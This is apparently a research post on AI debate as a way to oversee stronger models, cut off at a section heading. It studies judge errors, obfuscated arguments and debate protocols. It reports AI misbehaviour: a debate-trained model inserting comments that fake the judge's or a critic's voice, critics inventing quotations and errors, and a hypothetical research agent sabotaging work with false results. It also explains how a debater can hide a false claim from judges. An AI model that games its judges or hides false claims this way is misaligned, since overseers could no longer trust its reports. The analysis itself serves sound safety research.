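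A scaled-up version of an example from Wolitzky's notes shows why. A contractor knows whether a job will take 2, 6, 10 or 14 days, and wants the client to book three days more than the job needs. If the client believed exact figures, a contractor with a 2-day job would say 6, because 6 is closer to the 5 days it wants, so the client can't rely on exact figures. But if most jobs take 6 or 14 days, the client could book about 6 days on hearing "short" and about 14 on hearing "long". A contractor with a 6-day job wants 9 days, which is closer to 6 than to 14, so it truthfully says "short".

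The rough message still carries information because both people want longer jobs to get more days. A debater with an assigned side shares no such interest with the judge, since it argues for the same verdict whatever the truth is.

Having two advisers can help a great deal in some cheap-talk games. Wolitzky describes one in which the decision maker has a response that both advisers like least. If their reports differ, the decision maker chooses that response, so neither adviser gains by lying alone. A zero-sum debate has no such response, because anything bad for one debater is good for the other. A lab could drop the zero-sum rule and reward the debaters only when they agree, but the debaters could then earn the same reward by agreeing on a false answer.

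### Evidence that nobody can fake

Speakers reveal much more when they have evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of work that Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose sellers hold inspection certificates with grades from 1 to 5. A seller with a 5 shows it. Buyers then assume that a silent seller has at most a 4, so a seller with a 4 shows that too, and so on down. Because buyers are suspicious of silence, sellers reveal nearly everything, even without an opponent.

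An opponent matters more when the listener is less capable. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competing speakers. For a less informed decision maker, competition is not generally enough, but it works better when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed. This is close to the economic case for debate, where the judge knows less than the debaters and their interests are exactly opposed. But the speakers in this work provide verifiable information, and the honest debater in the leaked-data case has none for its final claim.

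*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) explains why rivalry brings out evidence. In its model, persuaders who do not yet know the answer choose which experiments to run, and the audience sees the results. A persuader can add to what a rival has revealed but cannot take anything away. If a judge leans towards "real" and has to name a winner, the advocate of "artefact" is losing, so it gains by running any test that might change the judge's mind. If the judge then leans towards "artefact", the advocate of "real" has the same reason to run another test. The process settles only when the judge is certain. This result assumes that each side can run any experiment without spending money or effort, but the debate recursed to the claim about the curve because nobody had a suitable test.

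Debaters do not need to prove everything. Lipman and Seppi (1992), in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, studied speakers who care about the decision and not the truth, as in lobbying, trials and political debates. They showed that a listener can still learn the full truth when such speakers can prove very little. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), their later paper, found that "surprisingly little provability is needed" even if the listener knows only that the speakers want conflicting things.

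In an example from Irving and colleagues at OpenAI, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who cannot see it has to decide which it is. The debaters can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. The honest debater says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The dishonest one replies that it is a blade of grass. The honest one answers that grass would also show green just above or below that spot. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which either can reveal. A debater who calls a claim false but refuses to reveal the pixel to disprove it has in effect conceded the claim. The group played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, although the judge could check almost nothing the players said.

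In the leaked-data case, the honest debater could use a test like the one Wu and colleagues ran, and show the model completing a supposedly unseen problem word for word. Suppose this is possible in 30% of artefact cases and never when the gain is real. If the judge says "real" unless a debater produces such a demonstration, the judge is right about all the real gains and 30% of the artefacts, but still wrong about the other 70%. Accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. The derivation no longer applies because the honest debater can now do something that a dishonest one cannot.

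Kovařík and Carey model debates in which the debaters reveal features of the world and the judge can verify one feature per debate. They leave lies out of the model, reasoning that an opponent could point one out and the judge could test and penalise it. One check is enough to keep debaters honest across many statements, because the opponent can direct it at whichever statement is false. The judge cannot make this check when the final claim rests on tacit judgment.

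### A weak signal of the truth

Factors other than evidence can also break the tie. The judge might have a slight ability to read the curve, or might know how often each expert has been right before. Lying might make a debater less convincing, or a later check on the claim might affect the debaters' rewards. In each case the truth would influence either what the judge sees or what the debaters gain. Human judges became more accurate during the debates in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, so at least one of the assumptions behind the tie must have failed there.

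*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* gives some evidence that lying puts a debater at a disadvantage, since models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But in pairwise comparisons, arguments that went against a model's beliefs were rated higher for quality, particularly for clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards the better-made argument could therefore favour the debater that doesn't believe its own case. Whichever debater spoke second also had a strong advantage, which changes how often each side wins but gives the judge no evidence about which side is right.

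A small advantage for honesty is not enough to overturn a confident opinion. Suppose the judge starts out 80% confident that the gain is real, and the debater arguing "artefact" sounds convincing in 60% of the debates where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. In 100 debates, it is right in 20 and sounds convincing in 12 of those. It is wrong in the other 80 and sounds convincing in 24. So even when it sounds convincing, the gain is real two times out of three, and the judge should still say "real". To change the verdict, the debater would have to be more than four times as likely to sound convincing when it is right as when it is wrong.

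### Many judges with the same bias

A lab can combine many weak signals into a strong one. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges as one remedy for belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. The French philosopher Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, larger groups are more likely to reach a correct majority. With 101 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

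A majority vote is less accurate than a single judge when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each of 101 judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Judges tend towards error when the true answer is the one that sounds wrong.

A judge's average accuracy can hide this reliance on plausibility. For example, judges might be right 70% of the time when the truth is plausible and 20% of the time when it is not. If the truth is plausible in 80% of cases, each judge is right 60% of the time overall, which seems high enough for Condorcet's theorem to apply. But a majority of 101 such judges would almost always be right in the plausible cases and almost never in the others. The panel's accuracy would be about 80% overall and about 0% when the truth is implausible, the same as that of a single judge who ignores the debate and picks the more plausible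 answer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes can be correlated even if the voters never speak to each other, because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. Votes can become independent again if we consider only cases in which those shared influences are the same. But some of these cases will be misleading, such as trials where witnesses seem honest but are lying, and each voter will probably get those wrong. Judges of a debate all read the same transcript, so a persuasive false claim in it misleads them together.

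Panels of AI judges share many mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far the errors of different models coincide when they choose the better of two responses. They used a standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91–93% of one set of comparisons. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a harder set about safety, they averaged 71% individually, but their majority vote scored only 68%.

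Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern with nine somewhat older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel agreed with the people on 72.0% of items, and the best single model did so on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, even when the method had access to the correct answers.

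Neither experiment involved debates, so the correlations could differ when judges assess a debate's final claim. More varied judges do have less correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models share few errors with small open-weight ones, and adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled its effective number. But the small models were much less accurate, so the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority vote of three leading models from different companies, which was right 93.3% of the time.

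Irving and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to better judges, identified either through independent tests or by comparing them with a stronger signal such as the majority vote. Comparing judges with the majority would backfire in the leaked-data case if most of them thought the gain was real, because a judge who correctly recognised the curve as a sign of a leak would look unreliable and lose influence.

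## What existing debate protocols do at the final claim

Since 2018, researchers have rewritten most of the rules of debate to fix weaknesses in earlier versions. Every version still ends with a person answering a question, and the proofs assume the answer is correct.

Barnes and colleagues explain that the theorem behind the 2018 game replaces the judge with an arbitrary fast algorithm. Whatever the algorithm outputs counts as right, so the theorem doesn't address the case where a lab's judge misreads the training curve and declares the gain real.

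When the OpenAI group tried this game with people, many debates never reached a clear final claim. The players took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The dishonest player could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or change the subject. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the truth.

### Questioning copies of a debater

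Under the group's structured rules, each round takes up one objection from the round before, so the debate narrows towards one claim. A debater can accept an objection, which takes it out of dispute. When no disputed objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge compares the last claim with and without the objection to it and decides which version is more accurate and helpful.

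The judge is also told to assume that exactly one debater is honest, accept anything both debaters agree on, and look for evidence of a lie, which is easier than weighing two whole arguments. This works well in the ice-cube debate, because the dishonest debater must eventually deny something that the judge can look up. In the leaked-data debate, neither debater's statement about the curve looks like a lie. To make the test harder, Barnes and colleagues also let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, so it could steer every debate towards a claim like the one about the curve.

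The group's main addition is cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it cannot adjust its answer to suit the later argument. Developers can easily do this with a language model by running the same model without the later messages.

In the iceberg debate, the dishonest player argued that the iceberg sinks lower when its air escapes, so its displacement increases and the water spills over. The honest player can ask an earlier copy of the dishonest player whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest player points out that total displacement need not increase even if the ice displaces more. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest player points out that the air escapes instead of sinking. A debater who gives both answers contradicts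 itself in front of the judge. In theory, questioning earlier copies extends debate from PSPACE to the class NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are far too long for anyone to write out.

Cross-examination would also help in some versions of the leaked-data debate. Suppose the dishonest debater claims to remember several excellent training methods that produced curves like this one. The honest debater asks copies of the dishonest debater to name them. If the dishonest debater made the methods up on the spot, the copies will probably name different ones, and the judge can see the mismatch without knowing anything about curves.

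But a debater trained on many such debates can learn to avoid details and give a stock answer, such as "about one in ten of these curves comes from a leak". Every copy of the debater can repeat the same false figure. Cross-examination exposes a debater who changes its story, so it would not expose this one, just as it would not expose an expert who sincerely held the same mistaken view.

The honest debater may even do worse than the dishonest one. If it invents reasons when asked, different copies may invent different ones. The rules let a debater ask a question perhaps ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. The dishonest debater could ask why the curve suggests a leak, collect one answer about an early drop and another about a lack of noise, and present them as a contradiction. The honest debater can protect itself by always replying that it knows from experience and cannot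 explain further, but that leaves the judge with two consistent experts who disagree.

### Human judgment as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) drops the earlier assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocol, the first debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the second points to one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem alone would take. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is, so a lab could train a model to draft long legal contracts while showing its raters only a few sentences of each.

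The proofs treat human judgment as an oracle, which is complexity theory's term for a black box that answers a question in one step. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they learned in training, while the judge's side of the protocol gets them by asking people.

People disagree, so a second version of the protocol treats each answer as that of a randomly chosen person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, in which one step is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. The first debater excludes a study and states a 75% probability that a person would see the flaw. If the second debater disputes that figure, the question goes to human raters. The first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%; otherwise the second wins.

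This version requires that small changes in the raters' answers not change the result of the whole calculation much. The average opinion of a thousand people meets this condition, but whether an odd or even number of them said yes does not, because changing one answer reverses the result.

Predicting the raters makes sense in the caffeine example, where the instruction was to remove studies with *clear* flaws, because a flaw that most careful readers miss is arguably not clear. It makes less sense for the training curve. If only 20% of the raters agree that curves of this shape come from leaked data, a first debater that reports its own 95% confidence loses if its opponent disputes the step. A debater that reports 20% is safe, even though it knows that the claim is true, and the rest of the calculation then uses the 20% figure. Asking more raters would only measure that figure more precisely.

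Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their results apply when the debaters can write out reasoning that people could have checked in full, given enough time, and a judgment from experience does not come with such reasoning. They also list as an open problem what happens when the oracle answers some questions wrongly. In everyday use, their proposal involves no raters, and users trust the first model's output unless the second objects. If both models had learned the raters' view of training curves, the first would report that the gain is real and the second would not object.

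### Flaws that neither debater can find

Writing out the full argument takes a lot of work and loses the main advantage of recursion, but it avoids obfuscated arguments, the problem Barnes and Christiano encountered when they tested recursive debate with people.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debate is over whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a quick test that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

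1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X, apart from possibly itself.

At least one of these is false. But an honest debater who could always tell which one to attack could also find the factors, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. The honest debater can therefore only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable.

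Further rounds don't help much, because the dishonest debater can keep splitting its claims. Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks some statement A that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then splits each of them in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and only one is false, so a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong, just as if the argument were sound.

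The researchers admit that the RSA example is too easy, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than following a proof. But for all the physics questions they were studying, they could build obfuscated arguments that looked much like honest ones. The honest arguments were also long, and one partly written example already had around 30 claims. To side with the honest debater at the end of such an argument, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

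Obfuscated arguments and tacit judgments both defeat recursion, but at different points. In the RSA debate, nobody can find the false step, but if somebody found a factor, the judge could confirm it with a simple division. In the leaked-data debate, recursion reaches the disputed claim within a few rounds and both debaters know whether it is true, but the judge cannot tell. Enough computing power would factor RSA-2048, but it would not help the judge understand training curves unless someone used it to run a new test.

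Both problems arise when an expert senses that an argument is suspect. The honest debater's natural reply to an obfuscated argument is that such arguments tend to hide mistakes, so the failure to find one means little. It then has to convince the judge of this, but Barnes and Christiano point out that it may know it only through "an intuition based on seeing many examples". In a reply below their post, a commenter imagines a debater who has solved many physics problems and feels that one approach will make things messy while another is cleaner.

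So the debaters could start a new debate about whether the argument is the suspicious kind, but that debate might also end in a tacit judgment. The judge would see one expert who finds the argument suspicious and another who finds it normal, much as in the dispute about the curve.

### Putting probabilities on claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* deals with obfuscated arguments without asking anyone to find the flaw. It gives the two AI systems different jobs. The prover answers the question and argues for its answer, while the estimator only states how likely each claim is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

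1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover earns more if the estimator's figure favours its answer.
2. The prover says whether this figure is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different figure for the original claim, the prover gains by having named the direction of the error correctly, and loses if it named the wrong one.
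4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the process repeats.
5. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of new estimates, and the prover gains or loses depending on how far the estimator's figure was from it.

The game between the prover and the estimator is zero-sum. Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. That is only 10 points too low for the nine true subclaims, and the prover cannot pick out the false one, so it has little to gain from hiding the flaw. The paper proves that a suitable estimator always exists and needs not much more computation than the prover.

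An honest prover can suffer from the same rule, because an estimator can undermine a long, correct argument by being slightly doubtful about every step. The guarantee therefore requires the argument to be stable. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of getting the wrong answer. An argument is *ρ*-stable if

chance of a wrong answer to the main claim ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

A low *ρ* means that the argument can tolerate some mistakes. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, removing the majority means overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so *ρ* is 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be right has a *ρ* of 10. The protocol rejects arguments that are too fragile, even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

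An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects the error. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement of the protocol, Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursion.

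### The training curve under prover-estimator debate

The argument about the leaked data would pass the stability condition easily. It splits "the gain is an artefact" into two subclaims, that the curve has a certain shape and that curves of this shape come from leaked data. Since both must be true, *ρ* is 2. The estimator accepts the first, so the prover chooses the second, and the judge has to decide it. The last reward is

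prover's reward = direction × (judge's answer − estimator's probability)

The direction is +1 if the prover said the estimate was too low and −1 if the prover said it was too high. The judge's answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Suppose the judge finds the claim about the curve unconvincing and answers no. If the estimator truthfully gave the claim a 95% chance of being true, a prover that calls this too high receives −1 × (0 − 0.95) = 0.95, and the estimator loses the same amount. With an estimate of 0%, the estimator would have lost nothing. Over many debates, it learns to predict the judge's answer. The prover then does best by answering that the gain is real, because its first reward depends on the estimator favouring its answer.

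The rewards make this worse because they grow by a factor of *ρ* from one stage to the next, so that an honest prover can recover any earlier losses when a human finally judges the estimator's lie. In this example, the first reward is worth at most 1/4, the check on the estimator's consistency at most 1/2, and the judge's decision at most 1. This is sensible if the judge is reliable, but here it gives the judge's mistake more influence on training than everything else in the debate combined.

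Developers would not notice the problem from the rewards either. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, they can check whether training has worked by looking at the prover's average reward, which falls below a known level if training has failed. That level is 1/4 for a debate like this one, and a prover that says "real" earns exactly 1/4 when paired with an estimator that agrees with the judge. The training looks successful because the theory treats the human answers at the bottom of the argument as the truth.

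Stability offers little protection against mistakes that judges share. In the drug example, if judges had a 25% chance of misjudging each study, the bound would be 4 × 0.25, or 100%, which guarantees nothing. For a single claim that most judges get wrong, the condition does not help. The paper lists protocols that reduce systematic human error as one direction for future work.

### An attempt to train the two roles

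The theorems prove that good strategies exist, but a lab also has to find them by training. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails*, using two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, as the prover and the estimator. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on passages several thousand words long. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, stood in for the human judge at the end of each debate, with repeated checks and a majority vote.

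Neither role learned much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover barely changed from the original model, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also failed to improve steadily. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator assigned nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

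Guan and Hou see a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what this kind of training can learn, and argue that scale is not the only cause. Their experiment cannot clearly separate the effects of this mismatch from those of scale. A model that cannot split a claim into relevant parts will fail under almost any rules, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete only 120 rounds. Their estimator also learned directly from the stronger models' verdicts on its subclaims, whereas in the theory it learns from the game's rewards. They acknowledge that their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they never tested obfuscated arguments.

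The result is even less informative about tacit judgment, since any competent reader could have settled the final claims by checking the passage. It does show that a lab can't assume training will produce the behaviour in the theorems, even when the last step is easy to judge.

### What a safety case needs from its judges

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, outline a safety case for a system trained by debate. Their imagined system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, in an isolated data centre, and sends back something like a research paper. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The leaked-data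 question could easily come up in this agent's research.

Their argument relies on an imaginary debate that follows every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every end point. This debate would be too large to run. The developers would have to show that the real debates give nearly the same answers as the complete one, and that the complete one is mostly right. Better protocols help only with matching the complete debate's answers. If the judges misread training curves, the complete debate contains the same mistake, and a perfect protocol reproduces it. Irving makes this point in a post on systematic human error, explaining that biased judges can break the underlying computation before the choice of protocol matters.

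Buhl and colleagues require human judges to limit only their systematic errors, because they expect random mistakes to average out over training. They also plan to use an AI model that imitates the judges, and this model must not introduce much systematic error of its own. But an accurate imitation would copy the judges' mistaken view of the curve.

It is difficult to show that the judges' errors are small enough. In mathematics, developers could compare verdicts with known answers, but good performance there might not carry over to questions without known answers. On those, they could look for familiar biases and check that the verdicts seem roughly reasonable. But a colleague with the same background as the judge would find "the gain is real" reasonable. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case, and say nobody knows how low the systematic error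 has to be.

They also say that some truths may be knowable only through tacit judgment, meaning rules of thumb learned from many examples, and they single out AI research as a field where taste and plans may be hard to defend step by step. They say this narrows the range of questions debate can answer. That is true if the protocol gives no answer to the rest. But when the lab asks whether the gain is real and the judge must choose, the protocol gives a wrong answer, and nothing marks it as less trustworthy than the others.

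They worry more about false claims that come with a persuasive argument. A debater might use one word in two senses, as in the iceberg debate. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't, and they hope someone will combine the two. A combined protocol would still accept the debater who says, whenever asked, that only one in ten of these curves comes from a leak.

Another of their suggestions, letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong, comes closer to addressing the problem. The honest debater could then stop the judge from ruling on what the curve means, but it would also lose its only argument for "artefact". A dishonest debater could also block claims that the judge would have decided correctly. Someone who knows which kinds of question people get wrong would have to rule on each block.

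Relying on the judge's first impression may be especially risky in safety research. Irving notes that many organisations plan to have AI systems do this research under methods like debate, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. When an AI system proposes such a scheme, the judge will often find it plausible that the scheme works.

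## What experiments show when the judge lacks the expertise

Since 2019, researchers have tested debate with judges who know less than the debaters, and several results are encouraging. How far they apply to a case like the leaked data depends on where each experiment's correct answers came from and whether the judge could check the step that decided the debate.

### Physics questions with surprising answers

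Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They had first planned a less demanding test of whether many online workers who read debate transcripts would do better than people who read only a single explanation. But online workers tend to hurry, and the debates also failed with able judges who took their time. The group also decided that a small statistical gain would not be enough, because if debate works as the theory says, honesty should have a clear advantage that everyone involved can notice.

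Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. The group chose problems that attentive judges often got wrong and that the debaters understood well. The judge's first impression was therefore often false, as it is in the leaked-data debate. Dishonest debaters often exploited this by dividing the problem misleadingly and then making claims that were each true. An honest debater who only attacked this division seemed to do worse than one who built their own case.

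The group excluded questions like the slinky one, which debaters could answer only from observation. The remaining questions had the misleading first impression of the leaked-data case but not its other difficulty, knowledge that the expert cannot explain. The group was looking for the easiest questions that debate ought to handle but didn't, and it would have learned little about its rules from a failure on the slinky question.

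They also wanted each question to have one clear answer, but while preparing the dishonest side of several promising questions, they found a reasonable case for a different answer. Many questions of research taste would fail this requirement too.

Even with these exclusions, free-form debate fell so far short of 90% that the group rewrote the rules, and it then encountered obfuscated arguments under the new ones. The physics debates show that correcting a false impression is hard even when the expert can explain everything.

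### Quotations that nobody can fake

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a much better result by giving debaters evidence the judge could trust. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story they had not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers. Many of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. In each turn, debaters could reveal up to 250 characters of the story, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew the quotation was genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

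Judges were right in 84% of the debates and in 74% of the sessions with one adviser. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, often by holding back evidence that an opponent would have quoted. Debate brought no benefit when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, partly because the model was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 78% of the time with two GPT-4 debaters and 80% with one GPT-4 adviser.

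Michael and colleagues also reviewed the roughly 25 debates that judges got wrong. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 29%, or about seven debates, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held. This is the danger in the leaked-data case, and it appeared here even though the judges rarely started with an opinion (in 91% of sessions, they began between 45% and 55% confident in either answer). Seven debates are too few to estimate how often intuition would mislead a judge who starts out 80% confident, but the risk is presumably greater.

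Judges in these debates could usually make the final inference themselves, since any fluent reader who sees the right passage can work out what a character meant by it. Michael and colleagues recognised that other kinds of knowledge might not reduce to a few quotations, and listed "debates about inductive knowledge" as an open problem. By this they meant complex patterns and lessons drawn from many examples, such as honed expert intuition, a speaker's feel for a language, or know-how in a specialised task. They proposed testing debate on such questions, or designing another way to get the knowledge out of AI systems.

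More recent theory treats this kind of knowledge as central. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins even though no known method solves that problem efficiently in general. AlphaFold probably succeeds because it has learned something about the cases that occur in nature. If so, much of what a capable AI system knows may be more like the reading of the training curve than the proof about the ice cube.

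### Judges who start with a false belief

The judges in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues began with opinions, and about half of them held a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a narrower question, such as whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research.

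Debate helped the human judges, who reached 57.6% accuracy, but a single adviser did not help them. Accuracy reached 65.3% when the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones. More confident verdicts were generally more accurate, and in a larger sample, the most confident 28% were right 75% of the time.

These judges moved away from false beliefs even though nothing in the debate verified the claims. They could still use ordinary knowledge, since most people can tell whether a story about aircraft and regulators is coherent. The dishonest side may also have been weaker than it would be after training. The debaters were models that their developer had tuned to be truthful, and the researchers had to tell them to keep to opposing arguments so that they would not drift towards the same position. Carro and colleagues note that their results concern average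 debates, not the worst claims that a determined opponent could find. No specialist checked the statements, but they concerned public facts that a judge could have looked up afterwards.

AI judges did worse when they started from a false belief. The researchers instructed several models to hold one and counted how often they still chose the true statement. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, and GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. Some of this may be role-play, because the instructions told the models to answer from an assigned point of view and also to revise it if the arguments were good enough. The result is still worrying for developers, who would mostly use AI judges in training.

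### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used an answer key only to measure the results. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone and at 74.7% when a critic argued against each solution. Training directly on the answer key gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The more useful finding was that with a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, while without one it fell. This matters because a developer who has no answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

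The transcripts show that without a critic, the model learned to insert comments in its solutions that pretended to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. With a critic present, the model did not develop this behaviour, but the critic learned to use bold type and emphatic language, and when the researchers weakened the judge, it made up quotations and errors. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate, so the researchers limited its statements to 150 words or fewer. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar outcome in a concurrent training experiment on easier mathematics problems, where solutions became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

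In a post about the work, the Google team says it can tolerate a critic that lies, because developers will discard the critic after training and keep only the model that writes solutions. This makes sense if the lies do not mislead the judge too often. In mathematics the judge has some protection because it can rework the problem, and Flash Lite could solve about two thirds of these problems on its own. A judge who has never trained a model has no similar way to check how a debater reads a training curve.

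In one of the smaller experiments, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. When they rewarded it for saying whether a solution was correct, it became accurate. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was hard to sway or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. So an expert system that could recognise the truth had trouble getting a weaker judge to accept it, even in mathematics, where it could point to the faulty line. An honest expert who can only report an impression would probably have more trouble.

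Best-of-n sampling is a cheaper way to study the same pressures. Researchers generate many attempts and keep those the judge scores highest, without changing the model. Arcadia Alignment, a group that does empirical research on debate, used this method on 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. On the programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge scored highest reduced accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought no clear further gain.

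Arcadia Alignment began with tasks that a program can check, reasoning that if debate training fails there, it will almost certainly fail on fuzzier ones. Success on checkable tasks wouldn't show that it works on fuzzier ones, because a critic that finds a bug gives the judge something to confirm. The group also noticed that honest critics, which had no private space to think, often announced several nonexistent flaws before reaching a real one, giving the judge good reason to doubt them.

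### Checking the critic or trusting it

Even in programming, a critic does not always help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when one does. One model proposed a solution, and a critic of the same strength could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems, scored by running tests, and 120 visual puzzles, scored against a hidden solution. The researchers tried five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge.

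The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings, compared with an unopposed proposer. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to treat the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the successful pairings, the critic might name an input on which the program fails, and the judge could work through it. In the unsuccessful ones, the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. In the leaked-data debate, the first condition holds because the honest debater is much better than the judge at reading curves, but the second cannot hold because the judge has no way to verify the claim.

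The researchers later added mathematics problems. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) reports improvements in five of eight combinations of models and subject. In one of the five, the gpt-oss models on mathematics, debate only avoided the harm caused by one-sided advocacy. The judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, was 0.746 after a debate and 0.682 after the proposer argued at length, but 0.750 when the judge read only the solution.

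The same post gives evidence that even the successful judges checked less than they appeared to. In the stronger Qwen pairing on programming problems, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, which explains part of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues think much of the benefit comes from a capable critic whose opinion the judge rubber-stamps.

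Rubber-stamping works well if the critic is usually right and gains nothing by misleading. One commenter objected that this sounded more like a grader with extra help than adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that their version was not adversarial and said they also wanted to train models in a zero-sum game. The difference matters for tacit judgment because a judge who defers to one sincere expert will accept correct readings of a training curve without understanding them, but when two experts give opposite readings, the judge has to choose which one to defer to.

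### Experts who disagree in earnest

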